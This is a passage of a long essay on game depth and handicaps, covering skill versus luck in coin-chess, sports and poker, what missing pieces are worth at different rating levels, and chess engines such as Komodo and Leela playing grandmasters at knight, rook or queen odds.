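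Even then, chess and Go differ in much more than length. A cleaner test would use only Go, with the same number of handicap stones on 9×9, 13×13 and 19×19 boards. If the extra thinking time needed to overcome the handicap fell as the board grew, that would support the prediction with the rules held constant. The test still wouldn't separate the effect of a longer game from that of a larger board, where each stone covers a smaller share of the points.

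### Measuring depth in units of effort

The deca-chess post proposes measuring depth in units of each player's own effort, in an attempt to stop repetition from inflating the measure. In a hypothetical tournament, every match has enough rounds to rule out luck, and the organisers ask each player to play half-heartedly in some matches and as hard as possible in others. The gap between a player's half-hearted play and best play is one unit, and depth is the number of these units that fit between the worst player and the best.

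If slacking lowers a typical chess player's rating by 200 points, the 2,050-point gap between a casual player and the champion is about ten units of effort. Turning each game into a ten-game match widens both gaps by about the same factor, so the answer is still about ten. The measure is also meant to give the same answer for coin-chess, a variant in which chance often decides the result before anyone plays chess.

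Measuring this would be difficult, since nobody can be sure how hard a player is trying. Time limits might be a rough substitute. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* compares the same players' average error size in standard and blitz games, although playing fast is not the same as playing lazily. For programs, a commenter suggested plotting rating against the amount of computation, on the theory that the curve levels off more slowly in deeper games. The post's author thought this sensible but distrusted ratings based on win probabilities, and preferred to ask only which player wins more than half the time.

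The commenters' main objection was that the new unit makes some trivial contests look even deeper. Effort doesn't make anyone taller, so in the height contest the interval between slack and best effort is close to zero and the number of intervals is enormous. Another commenter said the same of a contest over who has spent the most on a deck of Pokémon cards. The author agreed and suggested also measuring how much people improve over time with and without effort, but had no clean way to do it.

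The measure also leaves out the effect of match length on handicaps, since it assigns chess and deca-chess the same depth. If a player who wins 60% of games gives the opponent a two-point start, a ten-game match is about even, although the same start would decide a single game. The size of the handicap that skill can overcome therefore depends on both how much there is to learn and how many chances the better player gets to use it.

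## Coin-chess and poker: how chance shortens the skill chain

Playing ten games instead of one lengthens the skill chain of chess, while adding chance shortens it. The forum post *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* illustrates the effect of chance with coin-chess, which begins with the toss of a three-sided coin. Depending on how the coin lands, the first player wins, the second player wins, or the two play a game of chess to decide the result.

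If Ann wins a fraction p of her chess games against Bea, with no draws, her chance of winning at coin-chess is

P = 1/3 + p/3

To win 60% of the time at coin-chess, a player has to win 80% of the chess games. That takes a lead of 241 rating points instead of 70, so each level is 3.4 times as wide. The chain from a casual player rated 800 to a champion rated 2850 shrinks from 30 players to 9, even though the players need to know just as much about chess.

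Ann can't win more than two-thirds of the time, however good she is, so coin-chess would have no steps under Robertie's 75% standard. The cap also breaks the rule that rating differences add along a chain. The nine players form eight steps of about 70 points each, which add up to a 563-point lead for the champion over the casual player. In a direct match the champion wins 67% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of only 120 points.

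Playing more games can restore the better player's advantage. A player who wins 60% of chess games wins 53% of coin-chess games but about 60% of best-of-15 coin-chess matches, even though only five of the fifteen games, on average, would involve any chess.

### Skill and luck in a season's results

Michael Mauboussin, an investment strategist, places activities on a continuum from pure luck to pure skill in *The Success Equation* (2012). In a version that My Money Blog describes, roulette is at one end and chess at the other. To find where a sport belongs, Mauboussin uses a model that *Quantifying Skill in Sports with True Score Theory* (2024) sets out. Each outcome is the sum of skill and luck, and if the two are independent, their variances also add:

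Var(outcome) = Var(skill) + Var(luck)

Nobody can observe skill directly, but the variation due to luck is easy to calculate by imagining a league in which every game is a coin flip. Over baseball's 162-game season, the teams' win totals would then have a standard deviation of √162/2, or about 6.4 wins. *Calculating Skill and Luck in Major League Baseball*, from the Society for American Baseball Research, reports that the actual standard deviation from 2011 to 2016 was 10.95 wins. Subtracting the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) leaves a standard deviation of 8.91 wins for skill, so luck accounted for about a third of the variance.

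From 1901 to 1910, luck accounted for only 14%. The luck term was almost the same then, at 6.07 wins, but the teams differed much more in ability. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Mauboussin discussed this effect, which he calls the paradox of skill. When competitors become more alike in ability, luck accounts for more of the differences between their results, even if they have all improved.

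Farnam Street's *Michael Mauboussin, Interview No. 4* gives his estimates of luck's share in two other sports as 12% for basketball and 53% for hockey. The main North American leagues in both sports normally play 82 games a season, so if coin flips decided every game, team records would be equally spread out in both. The difference presumably comes from how unequal the teams are, which may depend on how many scoring chances a game contains.

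These percentages, and therefore a sport's place on the continuum, also depend on the number of games counted. A baseball team's skill explains about two-thirds of the variance in its season record, but only about 1% of the variance in single-game results.

*Ludometrics* (2018) points out another weakness of placing games on a single line from luck to skill, which is that a game can have a lot of both or little of either. Slot machines and poker both involve a lot of luck, but poker also has a great deal to learn, and nobody has found the limit of skill in poker or chess. Tic-tac-toe involves little luck and little skill. Coin-chess has all the skill of chess and far more luck, so moving it towards the luck end of the line would hide how much a better player knows.

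### Upsets that a stronger player could prevent

Jerdee and Newman keep luck and depth apart by giving each its own number. In their model, a fraction α of contests are coin flips and the rest follow a rating curve, so a player who would win a fraction p of the skill contests wins

α/2 + (1 − α)p

of all contests. Coin-chess is the case where α is two-thirds. An upset counts as luck in this sense only if it could happen against an infinitely good opponent. Mauboussin's 53% for hockey includes any result that departs from the teams' abilities, and many of those might disappear if one team were much better.

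If a game is shallow only because its current players are close in skill, a much stronger newcomer could win nearly every time. In coin-chess, though, even a perfect player would lose a third of the games.

It may be hard to tell from ordinary results whether a game involves chance or just has less depth. Between nearly equal players, coin-chess looks like a game with no coin and a third of the depth of chess, because both give the better player a third of the edge they would have in chess. The difference only shows up in lopsided pairings. Jerdee and Newman generally couldn't rule out α = 0 for sports and games, including Scrabble, because most contests were fairly even. They were confident that α was above zero in many of the animal hierarchies, where a typical pair was badly mismatched.

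### Chess with half the results replaced

Laws that treat a game as gambling if it depends "predominantly" on chance prompted Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020) to write *Measuring skill and chance in games*. They calculated Elo ratings for each game's players, choosing the constant K that best predicted the results. If skill matters a lot, the ratings spread out, while in a game of pure chance everyone ends up with nearly the same rating.

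To decide how wide a spread counts as "predominantly skill", they replaced a random half of the results from 4.25 million tournament chess games with coin flips, which included draws at the usual rate. They called the result 50%-chess. The table gives their figures for people who played at least 25 contests. Its last column is the number of contests after which a player who is one standard deviation better has a 75% chance of having won more than half.

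| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Score of a player one standard deviation better | Contests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 279 | 83% | 1 |
| Tennis | 219 | 78% | 1 |
| Chess | 172 | 73% | 3 |
| Tetris, two players | 96 | 63% | 7 |
| 50%-chess | 45 | 56% | 27 |
| Rummy | 36 | 55% | 43 |
| Skat (a German card game) | 29 | 54% | 65 |
| Backgammon | 25 | 54% | 89 |
| Poker, two players | 23 | 53% | 105 |
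| Yahtzee, two players | 21 | 53% | 127 |
| Crazy eights, two players | 15 | 52% | 239 |

Poker falls well below the benchmark. Duersch and colleagues had to replace about three-quarters of the chess results before the ratings were as tightly packed as in poker. A poker player better than 99% of the others in their sample would win 67% of the time against one near the bottom, a gap of less than two levels. In chess, the same comparison gives 99%. Each poker contest was a whole $3.50-entry tournament, played until one person had all the chips, so the figure for a single hand would be even closer to 50%.

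The Yahtzee results are a reason to be careful about attributing a narrow spread of ratings to chance. On the website that supplied the data, both players received the same dice rolls, yet Yahtzee still had a narrower spread than poker. Its players may have made decisions of similar quality, or the better decision may often have turned out worse on the next roll. The spread of ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

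The benchmark also depends on how much each person plays. When results are noisy, the best-fitting K is small (12 for 50%-chess, against 57 for chess), which keeps people with few games close to their starting rating. Among people with at least 100 contests, the standard deviation for two-player poker rises from 23 to 31, still far below the 57 it reaches for 50%-chess.

Lambrecht found that poker ratings were closer together in faster formats and at higher stakes, and more spread out in Omaha than in Texas hold'em. Faster formats probably leave fewer decisions in which to use an advantage, while high stakes may attract players who are more similar in skill.

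Professional poker players can still make a living, as one of the researchers did to finance his studies. They play many contests, often several at once, and look for weak opponents. The average gap between two opponents was 1.3 standard deviations in two-player poker, twice the figure for chess.

### A winning poker player over 100,000 hands

Cash games, which people can join or leave after any hand, allow a player's edge to be tracked from hand to hand. In *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) analysed 76.9 million hands of online no-limit hold'em from 2009 and 2010. They measured winnings in multiples of the big blind, a compulsory bet that sets the stakes. Players whose results ranked in the top tenth over six months won about 5 or 6 big blinds per 100 hands over the next six months, before the site's commission.

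The swings around that average are much larger. Potter van Loon and colleagues drew random samples of later hands from players who had earlier ranked in the best 1% and the worst 1%. The best group won an average of 21 more big blinds per 100 hands, but it was behind in 43% of the comparisons after 100 hands, 29% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 85 big blinds per 100 hands for each player.

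Consider a player who wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands with that standard deviation. After n blocks of 100 hands, the expected profit is 5n and the standard deviation is 85√n. If the total follows a bell curve, the chance of being ahead is

Φ(5n / 85√n) = Φ(0.059√n)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a bell curve gives a value less than x standard deviations above its centre.

| Hands played | Expected profit, in big blinds | Standard deviation | Chance of being ahead | Equivalent rating lead |
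|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 85 | 52% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 269 | 57% | 52 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 850 | 72% | 166 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 2,688 | 97% | about 600 |

The player needs about 1,850 hands to reach 60%, the equivalent of one skill level over someone who breaks even. At the usual online speed of 60 to 80 hands an hour, that takes 23 to 31 hours at one table. Playing 100,000 hands would take more than 1,250 hours, although experienced players shorten this by playing at several tables at once.

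Potter van Loon and colleagues say that skill dominates chance once the better group is ahead more than 75% of the time. If skill decided half the contests and coin flips decided the rest, the better player would win exactly 75%, the same ceiling as in 50%-chess. The best 1% of poker players passed this threshold against the worst 1% after about 1,500 hands, and the best 10% passed it against the worst 10% after about 6,500.

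### When chance helps the player without a knight

The earlier example of a knight worth 700 rating points shows most clearly how chance affects a handicap. The weaker player is rated 1500, and the stronger player starts every chess game without a knight. In coin-chess, the coin toss comes first, and the handicap does not affect it.

| Stronger player's rating | Score at chess without a knight | Score at coin-chess without a knight |
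|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 24% | 41% |
| 2200 | 50% | 50% |
| 2400 | 76% | 59% |
| 3000 | 99% | 66% |

Chance pulls every score towards 50%, so it helps the handicapped player only when the handicap is worth more than the lead in skill. The coin adds wins for the player rated 2000, who isn't strong enough to make up for the knight, and takes wins away from the players rated 2400 and 3000, who are.

The coin does not change the break-even handicap, because it makes both the skill lead and the missing knight count for less. A player rated 2200 can give a knight to one rated 1500 in both chess and coin-chess, although the skill chain of coin-chess is less than a third as long. The number of skill levels is therefore a poor guide to break-even handicaps when luck has shortened the chain.

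Luck that builds up during play has a similar effect. Suppose the poker player who wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands begins 100 big blinds in debt. Without luck, the player would certainly be behind after 1,000 hands and ahead after 10,000. With a standard deviation of 85 big blinds per 100 hands, the chance of being ahead is 43% after 1,000 hands and 68% after 10,000. With or without luck, the player's expected winnings equal the debt after 2,000 hands.

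A site's commission is a handicap that applies to every hand, so playing more doesn't help to overcome it. The commission in the data averaged about 6.6 big blinds per 100 hands. A player who wins 5 per 100 before commission and pays that average loses 1.6, and is more likely to be behind the more hands they play. Careful players can pay less because they put money into fewer pots, and sites refund part of the commission through reward schemes.

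Chance is most dangerous to a skilled player who is short of money. By a standard approximation, a player who stays at the same stakes will eventually lose a bankroll of B with probability e^(−2wB/s²), where w is the average win and s the standard deviation, both per 100 hands. With w = 5 and s = 85, a player who has 100 big blinds and can't add more has an 87% chance of going broke. The chance falls to 25% with 1,000 big blinds and 6% with 2,000. All three players are equally skilled and would win steadily if luck played no part.

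Mauboussin advises favourites to simplify a contest and underdogs to complicate it. For a stronger chess player who starts without a knight, complications can be worth seeking even as the favourite, because they provide more decisions in which to outplay the opponent. A coin toss provides no such decisions, so the stronger player should welcome one only when the handicap is too large for skill to overcome.

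## An amateur against Stockfish: what a missing piece is worth at each level of play

In the earlier examples, a missing knight was worth 700 rating points, but its value looks very different when an ordinary player meets a very strong one. For *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal played dozens of games against Stockfish 14 to find out how much extra material an amateur needs to win.

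An online calculator converted titotal's Lichess ratings to about 1100 on the FIDE scale. Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3549, so the Elo formula gives titotal about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game. For the handicap games, titotal removed pieces in the Lichess board editor and chose the site's strongest computer opponent, which took up to a second per move.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games | titotal's results | Stockfish's performance rating |
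|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | 9 wins, 1 loss | about 720 |
| Two bishops | 4 | 2 wins, 2 losses | about 1100 |
| Rook | about 50 | 1 win, at least 1 draw | about 1700 |
| Knight | a few | all losses | – |

The figures in the last column come from applying the rating formula to the results, assuming titotal's rating of 1100 is accurate. If titotal really played at 1400, every figure would be 300 points higher. The samples are also small, and titotal presumably got better at handicap games as the games went on, so the figures could be wrong by several hundred points.

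Against Stockfish, titotal kept every piece protected, checked each move for forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and pins (attacks on a piece that can't safely move), avoided clever tactics and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. The standard count values a pawn at 1 point, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9, for a total of 39 per side. Without its queen, Stockfish starts with 30, so titotal has 30% more. If the players exchange all the knights and bishops, titotal has 27 points to Stockfish's 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left for setting traps. titotal lost only once at queen odds, by blundering the extra queen.

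Players who receive odds have long exchanged pieces just to reduce the forces, and it works. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, complained in 1889 that odds taught learners this habit, which may be bad training.

### The rook in the corner

By the standard count, two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook, yet titotal split the games against Stockfish without its bishops and lost nearly all the games against Stockfish without a rook. According to titotal, this is because a rook starts in the corner, behind its own pawns, and is most useful near the end of the game. In the opening, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time the extra rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the material.

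In one of these games, titotal was still a pawn ahead and had a rook against a knight. Stockfish threatened a fork, so titotal moved the rook away, but to a square where Stockfish could give check with the knight and then fork the king and rook with a bishop. Only one move would have kept the lead. titotal's only win came from an opening in which most of the pieces were traded evenly, leaving each side with a knight and titotal two pawns ahead.

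In a 1999 article for *Chess Life*, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who later co-developed the chess engine Komodo, had estimated how much less a rook is worth early in the game. He examined nearly 300,000 games between players rated at least 2300 and compared their results with their ratings whenever the material was unequal. He valued a bishop at 3¼ pawns and added half a pawn for having both bishops. A rook was worth 5 pawns on average, but an eighth of a pawn less for each pawn its side had above five, because rooks need files that are clear of pawns. At the start of the game, when each side has eight pawns, this makes a rook worth 4⅝ pawns and two bishops worth 7, a gap more than twice as large as in the standard count.

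The grandmaster Roman Dzindzichashvili once made money from the same effect. He told Kaufman that he used to offer bets on playing a queen and eight pawns against two rooks and eight pawns. The rooks are worth a point more by the standard piece values, but with every file blocked, the side with the queen was much better off.

### A knight is worth less to a weaker player

A handicap's rating value also falls with the level of the players. titotal's essay quotes a rule of thumb from Kaufman, who rated himself at about 2400 and had given students a knight in many games. He estimated who could give a knight to whom on even terms:

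| Player who receives the knight | Player who gives it | Rating value |
|---|---|---|
| International master, about 2400 | – | about 1,000 |
| 1800 | 2400 | 600 |
| 1400 | 1800 | 400 |
| 1100 | 1400 | 300 |
| 900 | 1100 | 200 |
| Average eight-year-old | – | perhaps 50 |

Weak players lose pieces by accident, so an extra knight may be gone ten moves later, or the opponent may lose one too. They also don't know how to turn an extra piece into a win. titotal's father used to win without his queen when titotal was a child. As an adult, titotal could beat Stockfish when it played without its queen.

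A simple model shows how much accidents can reduce the value of an extra piece. Suppose two equal players gain and lose material by accident for the rest of the game, each player's net gain follows a bell curve centred on zero, and whoever ends up with more material wins. A player who starts a knight ahead, worth three pawns, then wins with probability Φ(3/s), where s is the standard deviation of the net gain in pawns. If s is 2, that player wins 93% of games, equivalent to a lead of about 460 rating points. If s is 10, the knight is small compared with the accidents, and the player wins 62%, equivalent to a lead of about 80 points.

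Data from real games show the same trend. *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018) plots engine evaluations against results for over 100,000 positions from games in which both players were rated within ten points of 2000. Being one pawn ahead gave an expected score of about 70%, as much as a 150-point rating lead. The rating lead gives that score at every level, but an extra pawn is worth less among weaker players and more among stronger ones.

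Even players rated 2000 sometimes fail to win with a huge advantage. The University at Buffalo's *Value and Points Expectation* (2025) estimates from the same kind of data that a player who was hopelessly behind still won about one time in 40, drew about one time in 20, or did some mix of the two. It can't be more exact because the curve records only the average score. Positions from the same game also share a result, so the sample is smaller than it looks. *Sliding-Scale Problems* reports that weaker players fail to win such positions more often.

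In 2024, Kaufman published a more detailed table for games with ten minutes per player plus ten seconds a move, using Chess.com ratings. A knight is worth 349 rating points to a player rated 1600, 442 to one rated 1800 and 570 to one rated 2000. These values are somewhat lower than in his older rule, which used a different rating scale, but they also rise with the player's rating.

The rating gap rises much more steeply for a queen. An 1800 player can give one to a player rated 1096, a difference of 704 points. Giving one to a player rated 1600 takes a rating of 3333, a difference of 1733. The table has no entry for a player rated 1800, because the stronger side would need more than 4000, the level that Kaufman expects of perfect play. On these estimates, nobody could give a queen and break even against opponents rated above some point between 1600 and 1800.

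### Two hundred points per pawn

A quicker way to estimate the effect of a handicap is to multiply the missing material by a fixed number of rating points. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, does this for AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. It assumes a rating of about 3500 for AlphaZero and uses Kaufman's figure of 200 points per pawn. A queen is worth nine or ten pawns, so without one AlphaZero should play at about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily.

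The figure of 200 comes from Kaufman's 1999 article and depends on an assumption. A player who is behind in material has often given it up on purpose, for an attack or better-placed pieces, so game results understate what material is worth. Kaufman assumed that such players had, on average, compensation for half of the missing material, which he called fair but arbitrary. This implies that the games showed an effect of about 100 points per pawn, which he doubled.

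Kaufman also reached 200 points by a second method. Moving first was worth about 40 points in master play. White's advantage amounts to half a move, so a whole move was worth about 80. Opening theory suggested that a pawn was worth two to three moves, and 2½ × 80 is 200. But he warned in the same article that the figure came from master games and that material would be worth less at lower levels and more among grandmasters.

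He himself used it only for a modest handicap. With all the pawns on the board, he counted a knight as 3½ pawns, or 700 rating points. Garry Kasparov, then rated 2815, should therefore have broken even without a knight against a player rated 2115.

For larger handicaps the sums stop working. Kaufman's 2024 estimates for Magnus Carlsen, whom he put at 2900 in rapid chess, are:

| Missing from Carlsen's side | Break-even opponent | Rating value |
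|---|---|---|
| Knight | 2200 | 700 |
| Rook | 2000 | 900 |
| Rook and knight | 1600 | 1,300 |

Adding the separate rating values of the rook and the knight would give 1,600 points, which is 300 too many. Once the knight is gone, the break-even opponent is a weaker player, against whom the missing rook counts for less. The error grows as more pieces are removed. At 200 points per pawn, a player rated 2000 who gives up a queen would break even against someone rated about 50, but the rating in Kaufman's table is 1191.

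For an engine rated 3500, the same table gives a break-even opponent rated a little over 1600, which is close to the forum post's 1500, but mostly by luck. A pawn is worth well under 200 rating points for weak players and more than 200 for strong ones, and the errors from assuming 200 at every level happen to cancel near that point. Kaufman's figure was an extrapolation, since few people had recorded serious games between a strong engine without a queen and players of known strength.

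### Grandmasters against Komodo

Engine matches against grandmasters provide better evidence, though mostly for smaller handicaps. In 2008 the engine Rybka played two matches against John Meyer, a FIDE Master, which is one title below international master. In the first, Rybka started each game without a knight and lost all four. A few weeks later it gave Meyer a pawn and the first three moves instead, and won 3–1.

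Komodo showed the same sudden drop. *Komodo Defies Odds vs Mikhalevski* reports that Komodo was unbeaten after 32 games against grandmasters at handicaps of up to two pawns, or of a rook for a knight. It lost every match at a handicap of a full knight.

| Opponent | Date | Score for the engine |
|---|---|---|
| David Smerdon | April 2020 | 1–5 |
| Anthony Wirig | July 2021 | 3–6 |
| Eugene Perelshteyn | November 2021 | 2–4 |
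| Ben Finegold | January 2022 | 2–4 |

Smerdon, an Australian economist and semi-retired grandmaster, had 15 minutes per game plus ten seconds a move. Doggers reports in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* that this was the first formal match in which a grandmaster accepted a knight from any opponent at rapid speed, and that about three-quarters of the predictions favoured Komodo. Smerdon recalled in *Knight Slays Dragon* that he gave the extra piece back almost at once in the first game, and Komodo then beat him soundly with material equal. He won the other five games by titotal's method of exchanging pieces at the right moments and winning the endings, one of which took more than a hundred moves.

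Kaufman concluded that a full knight was too much to give a grandmaster at that speed. In a 16-game match against Alex Lenderman, which Kaufman announced in *Komodo vs. GM Lenderman match*, Komodo played without a knight but received other concessions that partly made up for it.

The later three matches in the table were against Komodo Dragon, a stronger version. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) gives Dragon's combined record as three wins, eight draws and ten losses. That is 7 points out of 21, or 33%, equivalent to a deficit of 120 rating points. If the grandmasters played at about 2500, Dragon's performance rating without a knight was about 2380. For an engine rated 3500, the missing knight therefore lowered performance by about 1,100 points, close to Kaufman's rule for opponents of that class.

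The conditions varied, however. *Komodo Dragon vs GM Ben Finegold knight odds match* (2022), a forum discussion, records that Finegold also had five times as much thinking time as Dragon. In four of the six games, Dragon played without its kingside knight, which is a slightly smaller handicap than playing without the queenside one. Kaufman explained in the discussion that he tried to choose grandmasters who still played at about 2500. Finegold's rating had fallen about 50 points below that, but he was unusually good at fast chess.

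Going from two missing pawns to a missing knight thus turned an unbeaten record into four lost matches, although a knight is nominally worth only one pawn more. The difference is even smaller in engine evaluations. Kaufman's 2024 list puts two missing pawns at 2.03, when the engine also moves second, and a missing knight at 2.81. In the forum thread *Can Komodo give knight odds in standard chess*, Kaufman agreed that a knight was a far larger handicap than the evaluations suggested, but said he didn't know how to correct them without making the engine weaker. The knight may matter more partly because chess allows draws. A player who is a pawn or two behind can often still draw the ending, but a player who is a piece behind usually loses it.

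### Had Stockfish prepared for the wrong game?

titotal's results fit badly with Kaufman's table. By the table, a human rated about 1800 should break even without a queen against a player rated 1100. Stockfish was more than 1,700 points stronger than that human and lost nine games out of ten. Even if titotal was a few hundred points better than the calculator estimated, Stockfish without a queen seems to have played no better than a decent club player would have.

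Grandmasters have done much better in similar positions. Aman Hambleton reached 2100 on Chess.com while giving up his queen for a pawn in the first few moves of every game, and Hikaru Nakamura reached about 2500 in a similar experiment. The handicap was less than full queen odds, because the sacrifice won a pawn and could leave the opponent's king misplaced. The games were also fast, which favours the stronger player. Kaufman estimates that a three-minute game calls for about twice the handicap of a slow one. But the grandmasters also avoided exchanges, complicated the position and waited for mistakes, whereas Stockfish doesn't adjust its moves for a weak opponent.

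Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, raised a different objection in the discussion of titotal's essay: nobody had trained Stockfish for handicap games. Its developers test and tune it on games in which both sides start with all their pieces, and it would never lose a queen for nothing in the opening. A starting position without the queen is therefore unlike anything it has been optimised to play, while the human with the extra queen can play almost normally. Gwern pointed out that DeepMind retrained AlphaZero from scratch for each chess variant it studied, even when the change was as small as a ban on castling in the first ten moves.

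Another participant replied that queen-odds positions can be reached by legal moves in ordinary chess, whereas a variant that lets players capture their own pieces creates positions that can't. Queen-odds positions are rare, but an engine that learns by playing itself will have encountered something like them early on, when it was making terrible moves. Its search also has to examine many bad positions to reject them. Gwern answered that those early games were too few, too poor and too long ago to have had much effect on the finished engine.

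One test suggests that lack of training isn't a severe problem with a smaller handicap. In *Stockfish Handicap Matches*, Kaufman (2020) responded to an experiment in which Stockfish 11 scored 57.4% in 1,000 games without a knight against five engines rated below 2800. If Stockfish is rated 3500, playing without the knight lowered its strength by at least 650 points, perhaps less than it lowered Dragon's against grandmasters. But engine and human ratings come from different pools, and these opponents had no more training with an extra knight than Stockfish had without one, whereas a grandmaster can decide before the first move to exchange everything.

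titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish in these games by choosing traps that an amateur would miss. Engines could learn to do this too. From 2024, versions of Leela built for odds games reversed the queen-odds result, winning without a queen against players far stronger than titotal.

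## Leela's matches without a knight, rook or queen, 2024 to 2026

In November 2023, Leela's developers put a version of the engine that plays without a knight on the chess site Lichess. Anyone could challenge it to a game with 1 to 15 minutes per player, plus a few seconds per move (Leela Chess Zero, *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*, 2023). Grandmasters soon tried it, and versions without a rook or a queen followed.

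A time limit of 3+2 gives a player three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for every move. Chess players call this speed blitz. Bullet is faster, rapid allows roughly ten minutes to an hour, and classical allows more. In these matches the limit mattered mainly to the humans, because Leela usually moved within a second or two.

| Date | Opponent | Missing from Leela's side | Time limit | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Score for Leela |
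|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | 5+3 to 3+1 | 2, 2, 6 | 3–7 |
| Autumn 2024 | Alex Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 14, 2, 2 | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | 10+5 to 3+2 | 6, 7, 1 | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 1, 5, 2 | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 8, 1, 0 | 8.5–0.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 13, 2, 1 | 14–2 |
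| June 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 7, 5, 2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| July 2025 | Jaan Ehlvest | Queen | 3+0 | 3, 0, 1 | 3–1 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 18, 8, 5 | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, in return for a knight | 3+1 | – | 14–20 |

### Two grandmasters with the same rating

The grandmaster Matthew Sadler (2024) reports in *GM David Navara* that Navara, a Czech grandmaster rated 2688, prepared for his match by playing through more than 250 games. He also set himself five rules, which included exchanging queens, keeping positions quiet and watching the clock. Navara won the first two games at 5+3 so easily that he shortened the time limit to give Leela a better chance. He scored 4.5–1.5 at 3+2 but lost 1.5–0.5 at 3+1.

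By the autumn, Leela had a neural network trained for games without a knight. Marcogio9 reports that Leela beat Lenderman 15–3 in an unofficial match. If Lenderman played at about 2500, like the grandmasters who had beaten Komodo Dragon, Leela's performance rating was about 2780, some 400 points above Dragon's at the same handicap.

Liang, an American grandmaster rated 2687, agreed to play until one side had won six games. The match began at 10+5, and Liang could ask for a different time limit after every two games, according to Kaufman's *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024). All six of Leela's wins came at 3+2, where it scored 8–2, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). In the four slower games, Liang won one and drew three.

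Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, so their results at 3+2 give an idea of how much Leela improved in nine months. Its performance rating was about 2500 against Navara and about 2930 against Liang, a gain of 430 points. With only 16 games, the true gain could easily be 200 points larger or smaller. Navara's preparation may also have made Leela look weaker. A few weeks before the Navara match, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* had estimated its blitz strength without a knight at 2700, mostly from games against weaker players, which would make the gain 230 points. Faster hardware probably doesn't explain the improvement, since Leela used four powerful graphics cards against Navara and only one in January 2025.

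### An hour for Joel Benjamin

Benjamin, a three-time US champion, was 60 and rated 2473 when he played the first classical match between a grandmaster and an engine playing without a knight. He had advised IBM on Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, and had practised against Leela at knight odds at 10+3. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024) gives his record in those practice games as one win, 14 draws and 62 losses.

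With an hour on the clock, Benjamin won the match 4.5–3.5. In an exchange with Uri Blass (2025) in the same forum thread, Kaufman said that Benjamin had won the first two games and that Leela had saved a lost ending in the last. Leela scored 50% without its kingside knight and did worse without its queenside knight. After the first day, the team raised the number of positions Leela examined per move from 20,000 to 30,000. Leela then scored 3–2 in the remaining five games, though Kaufman accepted that this might have been luck.

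The next day Caruana, then ranked second in the world, played nine blitz games against Leela, which started without a knight. He drew one and lost eight.

### Nakamura's three matches

Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, drew a bullet match against Leela when it played without a queen. In May 2025 he planned to play three blitz games against it, this time with Leela missing a knight. He won the first, lost the next two and decided to continue until he won again. He never did, and he lost ten games in a row during the match (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). His score of 12.5% was still better than that of other players in the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version without winning any.

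The following month, Nakamura lost 9.5–4.5 to Leela, which played without a rook. He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025). By the Elo formula, Leela's lead over him was about 340 points without a knight and 130 without a rook, so giving up a rook instead of a knight reduced its lead by about 210 points. Conditions also changed between the matches. Nakamura had the white pieces in eight of the 14 rook games, which helped him, but Leela had a newer graphics card, which helped it. The small difference between the handicaps fits Kaufman's earlier finding that a rook is worth less while it is stuck in the corner.

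### A rook for the masters of Jerusalem

Blitz games leave some doubt about how well the humans were playing, so Blass organised and partly funded a classical event at the Jerusalem chess club on 29 November 2025. Nineteen players each played two games at 90+30 and earned money for wins and draws. They played together at the club, mostly on real boards, which made cheating with an engine impractical. Leela played up to 12 games at once on Kaufman's home computer.

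Leela's performance rating of 2321 in the 31 games without a rook would meet the standard for the FIDE Master title, which requires 2300 over 30 games. The opponents' ratings ranged from 1900 to 2463, and 12 of the 17 opponents were aged 12 to 23. Young players often improve faster than their ratings rise, and if these players were underrated, Leela's performance rating is also too low.

Leela's performance rating was higher against the nine titled opponents (2417) than against the rest (about 2210, by subtraction). In Leela Chess Zero's account of the event, Kaufman attributes the difference to early draws. Leela's settings assume an opponent good enough to score 50%, so it often allows a draw by repetition if the opening goes badly. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose. Underrated juniors among the weaker players would also lower Leela's performance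 rating against that group.

Most of Leela's 18 wins came from complicated tactics that a master could usually work out with enough time. Leela kept making the position difficult until the human overlooked something or ran short of time. One serious error typically made the game close, and smaller errors then decided it. The five human winners found ways to simplify into winning endings.

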